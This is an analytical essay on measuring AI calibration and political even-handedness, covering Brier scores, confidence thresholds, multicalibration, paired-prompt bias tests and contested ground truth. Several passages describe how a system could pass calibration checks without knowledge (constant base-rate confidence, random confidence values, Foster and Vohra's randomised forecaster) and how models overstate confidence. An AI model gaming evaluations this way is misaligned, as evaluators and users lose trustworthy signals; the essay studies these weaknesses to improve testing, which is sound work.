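Lower Brier scores are better, and an AI that always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the answers are. The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule": an AI gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, without exaggerating its confidence or playing it down. If it believes a claim with probability q and states p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

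Both measures need a lot of claims. If a perfectly calibrated AI rates ten claims at 90%, there is only a 39% chance that exactly nine of them are true. An evaluator would need nearly 400 such claims to estimate the share that are true to within about three percentage points.

### Calibration without information

When the evaluator groups claims by their stated probability, the Brier score splits into three parts:

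Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

- **Calibration error** is Σₖ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − fₖ)², the squared counterpart of ECE.
- **Discrimination** is Σₖ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − f)², where f is the fraction of all the claims that are true. It is large when the claims the AI rates highly are true much more often than the claims it rates low.
- **Base-rate uncertainty** is f(1 − f). It depends only on the questions, and is highest when half the claims are true.

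Suppose two AIs judge the same twenty claims, of which eleven are true. The more specific AI assigns a 90% probability of being true to ten claims, nine of which are true, and 20% to the other ten, two of which are true. The vaguer AI assigns 55% to all twenty.

| | Specific AI | Vague AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.1225 | 0 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
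| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.2475 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the specific AI helps anyone decide which claims to believe. A rule based on calibration alone would rate them equally. Developers could also easily satisfy such a rule by estimating what share of the test claims are true and having the AI give that number as its confidence in every claim.

An evaluator who wants to penalise vagueness needs to know which claims are true, because discrimination depends on the answers. Without them, the evaluator could still see that the vague AI never varies its confidence and require more variation, but an AI could comply by assigning high and low numbers at random, and the evaluator couldn't distinguish those numbers from ones based on knowledge. Calibration error depends on the answers too. So although the test doesn't rely on an approved answer to any one claim, it does rely on a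 whole set of approved answers, which is a serious difficulty where people dispute the labels.

Real confidence scores can resemble the vague AI's. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) derived a confidence score for true and false statements in eight languages. They compared the probability a model assigned to each sentence when told to expect a true statement with the probability it assigned when told to expect a false one. In English, the ECE was 0.158 and the AUC was 0.778 (guessing gives 0.5). In Hindi, the ECE was much better, at 0.060, but the AUC was only 0.581. A certifier who looked only at calibration error would prefer the Hindi scores, even though they barely separate true statements from false ones.

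A model can also rank hypotheses well while giving probabilities that are too low. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models results from published biology experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737. Half of the hypotheses were true, but the models' probabilities were mostly too low, and their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. An evaluator can correct the probabilities afterwards with a formula that maps them to observed frequencies, but fitting the formula also requires the true answers.

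### Reading confidence from words

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, so an evaluator has to turn the words into a number first. *MetaFaith* (2025) describes a common method. The evaluator splits a response into separate assertions and gives each one a score for decisiveness, from 0 to 1, and another for the model's intrinsic confidence. The faithfulness of the response is

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

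where N is the number of assertions. The paper's example is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961." Suppose the model is certain that he is a politician and 90% confident of the year, and that readers take "possibly" to mean 50%. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, so F is 0.8. The model has undersold what it knows.

Researchers can estimate a model's intrinsic confidence by asking it the same question many times and checking how often its answers agree. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that a measure of this kind was the most robust of those it tested, though it takes a lot of computation.

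*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls the match between wording and intrinsic confidence "faithful calibration", and distinguishes it from calibration against facts. This matters for contested claims because faithful calibration needs no answer key. An evaluator could check whether a chatbot's wording of a claim about the minimum wage fits its internal confidence of 65% without having any view on wages. In effect, this extends the honesty test from yes-or-no beliefs to degrees of belief, and it has the same weakness. A model that is wrongly certain gets full marks for sounding certain, so the test can't show whether the confidence was warranted.

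Converting words to numbers also involves a choice, because "probably" has no fixed value. If a model that is 70% confident writes "probably", readers who take the word to mean 60% will underestimate its confidence, and those who take it to mean 85% will overestimate it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* therefore represents the confidence a phrase conveys as a spread of values instead of a single number. An arbiter would still have to decide how much of that spread to tolerate. Publishing the conversion in advance and applying it to every topic would keep the arbiter from reading the same word strictly for one party and loosely for another.

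*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that a model can be calibrated internally and still mislead its readers. DeVilling imagines a model that is internally 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it words every answer as "The answer is X", so users who trust the wording will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling attributes the confident wording to training on human ratings, because raters prefer fluent, complete answers to hedged ones. The paper is conceptual, and its examples are illustrations.

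DeVilling concludes that better calibration metrics are not the solution. That seems too strong, because the evaluator in his example scored the wrong thing. If the evaluator reads the flat wording as 100% confidence, the ECE on those 50 questions rises from 0 to 0.30 and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30. Still, his argument shows that a standard has to score what readers see, and that a developer's chart of well-calibrated internal probabilities isn't enough to meet it.

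In another of his examples, a student asks a contested question, what caused the Bronze Age collapse. The model assigns 40% probability to invasions by the Sea Peoples, 30% to climate change, 20% to the breakdown of interlocking economies and states, and 10% to other theories, but it answers that the Sea Peoples caused it. No future event will settle the question, but an evaluator could still fault the answer because it expresses far more than 40% confidence.

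*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models report with their internal confidence, which is implied by the probabilities they assign to their answers. Models trained to follow instructions often reported higher confidence, with larger gaps between the two measures and worse calibration. Prompts that suggested an attitude inflated reported confidence without bringing it closer to internal confidence. When a model reported a wide range of confidence values, they could still help rank answers by reliability, but they were not calibrated.

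### How well calibrated current models are

All the direct evidence comes from questions with known answers, and results vary widely by model and task. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random and reported 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

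Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The researchers call the models with the lowest scores the best calibrated, but the Brier score also rewards discrimination, so a knowledgeable model can do well even if its stated confidence is somewhat off. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was underconfident on all four types of question.

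Tests of newer models show large errors in both directions:

- **Answering questions from evidence.** In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.
- **Identifying the author of a text.** In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time, whereas the Claude models understated their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon.
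- **Solving open problems in mathematics.** Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open conjectures. Its average estimate was 61.7%, and it resolved 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, when saying 10.3% every time would have scored about 0.09.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing which text a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence either did not predict which answers were right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a high number mainly indicated which model had produced it.

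GPT-5.6-Sol was overconfident when answering questions from evidence and underconfident about biology, so an evaluator can't assume that a model calibrated on one task will be calibrated on another. This is a problem for the proposal, because a certifier would have to test a model on settled questions and assume the result holds for unsettled ones. Even within a single test, good average calibration can hide differences in calibration between groups of claims.

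### What post-training does to calibration

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers use example answers, human preferences and other rewards to shape it into an assistant. Pretraining tends to produce good calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a model systematically gave too much probability to some class of texts, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the error. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and poorly calibrated after it.

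*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) suggested that post-training reduces fabrications but makes models somewhat less calibrated. More recent work suggests that the effect on calibration may depend on the type of post-training. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared successive versions of four small open models. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on human-style preferences than after the previous stage, in which they had learned to imitate example answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a 2026 analysis that found the same pattern, in which imitation tended towards calibration and optimising for rewards towards overconfidence.

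The damage is at least partly reversible. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that calibration improved when researchers asked models trained on human feedback to state their confidence in words, and improved further when the models first listed several possible answers. Developers can also reward calibration directly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model reached calibration comparable to that of frontier models, although it had far less factual knowledge. Igoe and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter open model with proper scoring rules, and every version beat the constant 50% forecast in all three areas of biology they tested.

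These results help the proposal, since a standard is easier to defend if companies can meet it. They also make it harder for developers to present overconfidence as an unavoidable feature of the technology. But this kind of training requires many questions with known answers, so developers have to hope that calibration carries over to contested claims. Igoe and colleagues found some encouraging evidence when they trained a model on two of three areas of biology and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over, but its discrimination did not. However, half the hypotheses in every area were true by design, so the model may partly have just learned to give probabilities near 50%.

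### Confidence thresholds in tests

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the overconfidence on the tests developers use. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the other gave partial credit at most.

They propose writing a confidence threshold, t, into the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

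q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's probability of being correct, q, is greater than the threshold, t, so a model scores best by answering only in those cases. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. An evaluator can check a model without asking it to state a probability, by varying the threshold and seeing whether the model's answers and errors change accordingly.

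*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time, while GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time, wrong 20.8% of the time, and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

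They also tried the method on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the scoring rule as partial credit for not answering. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering. The researchers then had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. This safeguard raised every model's score when the rule was stated, but it lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, which would discourage a developer from adopting it.

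Moon's follow-up in November 2026 shows how an evaluator could mistake a model's response to such a test for caution. At a threshold of 75%, telling small open models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% then lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the option to abstain and ignoring the threshold. Even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct, they barely took the threshold into account.

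Larger models can be sensitive to wording as well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o hardly affected Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, 13 made Gemma decline more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. An arbiter who relied on a single prompt could fail a model that would follow the same instructions worded differently.

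Developers can train models to follow thresholds, although early attempts failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, a team led by ByteDance (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a common training method that compares several answers to the same question and rescales their scores by how much they vary. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the rescaling makes a 9-point penalty look the same as a 1-point penalty, so the model doesn't learn to adjust to the threshold. The team removed this step and kept the largest penalties from dominating the training. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% threshold.

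A threshold is attractive for a truthfulness standard because the arbiter can announce one number for every topic without saying how confident an AI should be about any particular claim. Kalai and colleagues even suggest in their 2025 paper that the exact thresholds could be arbitrary or random. However, somebody still has to mark the answers right or wrong, and the scoring does not allow for hedged answers. At a threshold of 75%, a chatbot that is 65% confident in a claim about the minimum wage should say "I don't know", even though a careful statement of the evidence would be more useful. A high threshold would therefore lead AIs to leave many contested questions unanswered, and an arbiter who could set it separately for each topic could choose which topics AIs avoid.

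## How a well-calibrated AI can still be slanted

A calibration score is an average over the questions an evaluator chose, so an AI can score well while making opposite errors that cancel out. Suppose an AI gives 70% confidence to each of 200 political claims, half favouring one side of politics and half the other. If 80 of the first hundred claims and 60 of the second hundred are true, the AI is perfectly calibrated overall, because 140 of the 200 claims are true. But it is underconfident in claims that favour the first side and overconfident in claims that favour the second.

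| Claims | Stated confidence | Claims that are true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 favouring side A | 70% | 90 | 20 points underconfident |
| 100 favouring side B | 70% | 50 | 20 points overconfident |
| All 200 | 70% | 140 | None |

The AI is perfectly calibrated overall, but readers who relied on it would trust side A's claims too little and side B's too much. If it put its confidence into words, it would call every claim "likely", even though only half of side B's claims are true.

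The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. If the evaluator had asked about 150 claims from side A and 50 from side B, and the same share of each side's claims had been true, 80% of all the claims would have been true and the AI would have looked 10 points underconfident. With the mix reversed, it would have looked 10 points overconfident. An evaluator could therefore make the same AI look underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident by changing the mix, without misreporting anything.

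How the evaluator groups the claims matters as much. Suppose half of each side's claims are about economics and half are about crime. On each topic, 45 of side A's 50 claims and 25 of side B's 50 are true, so 70 of the 100 claims are true. An evaluator who checked calibration by topic would again find no error, because the slant shows only when the claims are split by political side.

Even that split shows only how the AI handled these particular claims. Side B's claims might be true half the time because the evaluator took them from campaign slogans but took side A's from policy papers. Another evaluator could collect claims that reverse the result.

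### Calibration within groups

The technical fix is multicalibration, which requires an AI to be calibrated within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* for predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. They worried about a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. The algorithm is calibrated for that community, but it harms the members who would certainly have repaid.

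Their definition starts with a collection of groups, C, which may overlap. For each group S in C and each confidence value v, the evaluator takes the members of S to which the algorithm gave the value v. The algorithm is α-multicalibrated if, for all of these sets (apart from very small ones),

|v − average true probability in the set| ≤ α

In the 200-claim example, v is 0.7 and the averages are 0.9 for side A and 0.5 for side B. Both averages differ from v by 0.2, so the AI fails for any α below 0.2 if C contains the two political sides. If C contains only the two topics, the AI passes even when α is zero.

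Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also provide an algorithm that uses examples with known outcomes to adjust predictions step by step until they are multicalibrated. It can start from any existing predictions and doesn't make them less accurate, as measured by squared error. In the example, the correction would raise side A's claims to 90% and lower side B's to 50%, improving the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. A developer therefore wouldn't have to give up accuracy to meet such a requirement.

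An arbiter cannot demand calibration within every possible group. One such group is "all the claims that turn out to be true", and an AI could be calibrated on it only by knowing every answer. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only within groups that are reasonably large and that a fairly simple computation can pick out from the data available beforehand, for instance by combining four attributes. This also protects the AI from an auditor who searches the results afterwards for a group on which it did badly, since it may have done badly there only through bad luck.

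The size requirement matters because chance alone can produce a large calibration error in a small group. The researchers' first estimate of how many labelled examples their algorithm needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but it also grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest group's share of the population, so halving that share multiplies the estimate by 64. They then improve on this estimate, but small groups still require many labelled examples.

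Someone has to choose the groups for political claims. Left and right are obvious choices in a country with two main parties, but some disputes divide each party, and a claim that helps a government one year can hurt it the next. An arbiter who listed only the two main parties would miss an AI's unfairness to separatists or a religious minority, and an arbiter who wanted to hide a slant could group claims by topic alone. The choice of groups is easier to check than rulings on single claims, because the arbiter can publish the groups in advance. If the claims and answers are also public, critics can add their own groups and repeat the calculation. They would still have to accept the answers, and people also dispute where those should come from.

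Forecasts that are calibrated within groups can also draw a different complaint. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an algorithm that forecasts rain a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. It gives each day an 80% chance of rain in the first city and a 20% chance in the second, and it then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that her city's sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's, yet they were given a much higher chance of rain. The researchers reply that nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny.

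Supporters of side B could make the mayor's complaint about the corrected AI, which gives 90% to side A's true claims but only 50% to side B's true claims. The researchers' reply works here only if the AI had no way to tell which of side B's claims were strong and which were weak. An AI that gives every side B claim 50% because of who makes it is doing what the lender did. An evaluator could expose this by also checking calibration on a narrower group, such as side B's claims supported by randomised trials.

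### A forecaster with no knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can still pass a calibration test by choosing forecasts partly at random. Any fixed forecasting rule will fail on some sequence of events, such as one in which it rains on exactly those days when the rule gives less than a 50% chance of rain. A forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of events.

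In a randomised forecast, the forecaster might say 25% with probability one half and 60% otherwise, to take an example from the lecture slides of Hart (2015), a game theorist. One simple strategy works as follows:

1. The forecaster uses only round numbers (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and records how often it rained after each one.
2. If one of these numbers has matched the frequency of rain so far, the forecaster uses it again. Otherwise the forecaster looks for two neighbouring numbers, such as 50% and 60%, where it rained on more than 50% of the "50%" days and on less than 60% of the "60%" days. Such a pair must exist, because a forecast of 0% can only be too low and a forecast of 100% can only be too high.
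3. The forecaster picks one of the two at random. Rain will worsen the record of the lower number and improve that of the higher one, and a dry day will do the reverse. By weighting the choice according to past errors, the forecaster can make these effects almost cancel on average, whatever the weather does.

After enough days, it will have rained on roughly 50% of the "50%" days and 60% of the "60%" days, even though the forecaster never looked at the sky. Mathematicians later extended the idea to many other tests, so announcing a list of groups in advance would not stop a forecaster from passing this way.

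A regulator who relied on an AI's public forecasting record would therefore have to check its discrimination as well as its calibration.

This strategy is much less of a threat to ordinary tests of chatbots. It works only if the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and an evaluator who asks 200 questions at once and keeps the answers secret doesn't provide that feedback. Many contested claims are never settled, so neither the strategy nor the test can be used on them. An evaluator can also ask the same question several times, and a model that picks its confidence at random will tend to give different numbers.

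### Judging how an AI weighs evidence

Another response is to examine how an AI treats evidence, whichever side its conclusions favour. David Rozado, a computational social scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, propose this in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*. They want to give each model two scores.

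**Viewpoint preference (VP)** measures how much more favourably a model describes one side's people, institutions and opinions than the other's, whether or not the facts justify the difference.

**Epistemic integrity (EI)** measures how well the model handles evidence. It combines three kinds of test:

- turnabout tests, which check whether the model applies the same standards to evidence when only the political cues change;
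- tests of whether it can reproduce each side's arguments convincingly and without caricature;
- tests of whether it recalls facts correctly and makes calibrated forecasts, regardless of which side they help.

They then calculate ideological bias as

Bias = VP × (1 − EI)

If both scores run from 0 to 1, a model with a preference of 0.6 and an integrity score of 0.5 has a bias of 0.3. If its integrity rises to 0.9, its bias falls to 0.06. At perfect integrity, the bias is zero no matter how strong the preference is, because Rozado and Tetlock do not count a preference as bias in a system that follows the evidence rigorously.

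That is reasonable for factual claims but not for values. A model could recall every fact, forecast perfectly and argue both sides well when asked, yet praise one party's idea of fairness in its other answers. The formula would give that model a bias of zero, and would do the same for a model that ignored evidence but ended up in the political centre. Somebody also has to decide how much each test contributes to the integrity score. The calibration test would need a separate result for each political side, because otherwise the AI in the 200-claim example would do well on it.

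The turnabout tests are the most useful part for judging AI on contested claims because they don't require an answer key. An evaluator could write two descriptions of a minimum wage study with the same sample and method, one in which it finds large job losses and one in which it finds none. If a chatbot calls the method weak only when the study finds job losses, the evaluator can identify a double standard without knowing whether minimum wages reduce employment.

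In a 2026 update to the project, Rozado reported results for 30 language models. In the first set of experiments, the models judged material such as mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs while the researchers varied the politics of the person attached to it. On average, the models slightly favoured people on the left, and more capable models did so less. In the second set, the researchers varied the politics of the evidence, for example the source of a news article or which side a policy's results favoured. The lean to the left was larger in these experiments, and more capable models did not lean less. Telling models to ignore political cues or to reason for longer reduced the lean but did not remove it. The researchers have not yet given people the same tasks, so it is unclear whether the models are more or less consistent than the people who would judge them.

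A double standard in the second set is not always a mistake. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that the source of a claim should make no difference when a reader can inspect the claim directly, but that most of what AI systems encounter is testimony. Anyone can check a proof line by line, so its author's politics are irrelevant. A news report may deserve more weight if its source had something to lose by publishing it. An employers' federation that finds a higher minimum wage harmless is more persuasive than a trade union that finds the same. According to the paper, this reasoning is acceptable only if the model applies it symmetrically, so the union should gain the same extra credibility when it reports that a higher minimum wage caused job losses. An evaluator can test this by swapping the sides, again without deciding who is right about wages.

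### Paired-prompt tests

AI companies have mostly adopted a simpler test, in which they give a model two requests that mirror each other politically and compare the responses. One request might be for an essay in favour of raising the minimum wage, and the other for one in favour of abolishing it. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for the first and one paragraph with a warning for the second, it has treated the two users unequally.

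Anthropic published its version in November 2025. A language model reads both responses and grades whether they engage with the two requests equally well. Harvey's article *Anthropic* (2025), written for the trade site eWeek, describes how the company tested six models, including competitors', and released the data so that others could check the results. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. By October it had announced 99% for three newer models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

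The choice of grader affects these figures. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading a sample of 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 to check the company's own Claude grader. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders differed on whether an evasive answer counts as equal treatment, which is a judgement about what the user was owed.

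An outside check of the October result was too small to confirm or refute it. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the material it found on the 99% score did not give the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error. The site ran its own 36 pairs on Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and two models from other companies, with a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge rated the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate between about 82% and 98%, and it comes from a different test than the 99% score.

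High scores also partly reflect what companies train for. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and describe opposing views well enough that people who hold them would accept the description as their own, a standard known as the "Ideological Turing Test". Anthropic was defending itself against accusations of political bias at the time. A model trained on these aims should do well on a test of them, but it may still be slanted in ways the test does not cover.

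OpenAI considers multiple-choice political quizzes too narrow, so it evaluated ChatGPT with open-ended questions that resemble ordinary use. It drew topics from the platforms of the US parties, wrote reference answers based on its own rules for model behaviour, and scored responses for five kinds of bias. The scores therefore depend partly on OpenAI's idea of a fair response. The evaluation left out answers that rely on web search, where the selection of sources could introduce another slant.

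A test can also record which way a model leans. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a judge model compares responses on paired topics, looking for techniques such as leaving out inconvenient information. It scores the difference from 0 (no detectable bias) to 2 (clear or frequent bias) and labels its direction left, right or none. Direction matters because failing 5% of pairs is more worrying when every failure disadvantages the same side than when the failures are random.

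### Equal treatment of unequal evidence

Equal treatment is a sensible standard when users ask for help making a case, because the AI doesn't vouch for the essays it drafts and each user deserves a good one. Equal treatment is a poor standard for factual questions. The AI in the 200-claim example is unfair because it treats the two sides identically, yet it would get a perfect score on a paired test that compared confidence. The corrected AI, which gives side A's claims 90% and side B's 50%, would fail the same test. When one side's claims are better supported, an arbiter cannot require both equal confidence and calibration within each side.

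Rozado and Tetlock similarly point out that a neutral answer can be inaccurate when one of the views is wrong, as with a flat Earth. They note that a US executive order of July 2025 requires AI used by the government to be both neutral and truth-seeking, but doesn't specify what should happen when the two conflict. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, arguing that true neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable, so developers should aim to approximate it.

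One such approximation replaces the evaluator's judgement with the public's. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, proposes asking people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choosing the answer whose lowest approval rating from any side is highest. If 85% of one side and 40% of the other approve of the first answer, and 65% of both approve of the second, the second wins. This makes good sense for disputes about values. On factual disputes, the method rewards an answer for satisfying people whether or not it is right. Someone also has to decide which sides to survey, and if believers in a flat Earth counted as a side, their disapproval could block an answer that everyone else approved of.

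A defender of paired tests could limit them to tone, effort and willingness to help, and leave confidence to a calibration test. This would avoid the conflict only if the evaluator could find requests that are mirror images. "Write a speech for the Democrats" and "Write a speech for the Republicans" are close enough, but it is much harder to find a mirror image for the question of whether vaccines cause autism. To call two factual claims a fair pair, an evaluator has to judge that the evidence supports them about equally well, and the proposal was meant to avoid that kind of judgement. Turnabout tests avoid most of this difficulty because both versions use the same evidence.

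### A target of 67%

An evaluator can also decide how often an AI ought to sound uncertain, without comparing two sides. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) provides an example. The paper is about the reliability of automated audits, in which one language model looks for patterns in another's behaviour. Such auditors often report patterns that aren't there, and the paper's method, DISCO, limits the expected share of reports that are false.

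In one of five demonstrations, a Gemini model acting as an auditor looked for contested topics on which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was overconfident. The suggested questions included whether seed oils cause inflammation and what caused the Bronze Age collapse. A program counted an answer as unhedged if it contained no words from a list of hedging terms. According to the auditor's instructions, a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time, so the auditor reported overconfidence on a topic if significantly more than 33% of the answers were unhedged. The paper gives no source for the 67% figure.

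The audit was very reliable by its own standard. DISCO reported about 12 patterns of overconfidence per run, and nearly all held up when a separate agent tested each with 100 new questions. When the auditor asked GPT-4o-mini to describe its own habits instead, it proposed between seven and eight patterns per run, and on average fewer than one held up.

However, the statistical guarantee covers only whether the unhedged rate exceeds 33%, not whether 33% is the right limit. Suppose a model leaves out hedges in 45 of 100 answers about nutrition. With a target of 67% hedging, the excess is statistically significant and the auditor reports overconfidence. If the target were 50%, the same answers would pass. Another demonstration in the paper compares the lengths of English and French recipes and uses a baseline of 10%, because the English version is rarely shorter. That baseline describes how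 models usually behave, whereas the 67% target prescribes how they should behave.

Madras and colleagues use 67% to demonstrate a statistical method and do not propose it as a rule for AI companies. Still, an arbiter who borrowed their test would also adopt its ways of deciding what is contested and what is hedged. The auditing model selects the contested topics, so the list could include a question that most specialists consider settled. Under the word list, an answer with a single "may" in 500 words counts as hedged, and a flat statement counts as overconfident even if the evidence for it is strong. The test doesn't measure calibration, because it never checks whether the claims are true. The target also doesn't prevent slant. If an AI made equal numbers of claims for each side, it could reach 67% by hedging every claim that favours one side and only 34% of those that favour the other.

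## Who decides the ground truth for a contested claim

An evaluator can measure calibration only on claims with known answers, and most contested claims have none. To score an AI that assigns a 65% probability to the claim that minimum wages reduce employment, the evaluator needs either an answer to treat as correct or a calibration target to treat as reasonable. Either could come from an official body, a consensus of experts, a majority vote among people who label the claims, or a later event. Some methods use no answer key. An evaluator can also test the AI on settled questions and assume that its calibration carries over to contested ones. Somebody has to make a choice in every case, though some choices are much easier to abuse than others.

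### Official bodies

The easiest solution is to adopt a government agency's position. A regulator could fault an AI for expressing more or less certainty about vaccines than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and anyone could look up the CDC's position. But whoever ran the agency would then decide how confident every AI may sound.

An agency's position can change quickly, as the CDC's did when it revised its *Autism and Vaccines* page in November 2025. The CDC had previously written that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism. In the revision, it called the claim that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" and argued that research had not excluded a possible causal role for the vaccines that infants receive.

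The revision mostly changed how much certainty the CDC expressed, and it did not assert that vaccines cause autism. For the infant vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, the agency cited reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 that had found too little evidence to decide either way. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, it acknowledged that reviews had found no association, with a high strength of evidence, but then listed reasons to doubt the underlying studies. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed with an asterisk, and a footnote explained that the CDC had kept it under an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

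More than 40 medical, public health and patient groups objected in the American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). They wrote that researchers had studied a possible link between vaccines and autism for more than 25 years and had all concluded that there was none. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, counted more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people, according to NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). Some of the reviews the CDC cited came from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The Academies replied in their *Statement on CDC's Changes to Guidance on Vaccines and Autism* (2025) that the CDC had left out the wider context of their work, and that they supported the statement that vaccines do not cause autism.

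The medical groups have a much stronger case. But an arbiter who used the CDC's page as the ground truth would have accepted an AI's flat statement that vaccines do not cause autism one week and faulted the same statement as overconfident the next.

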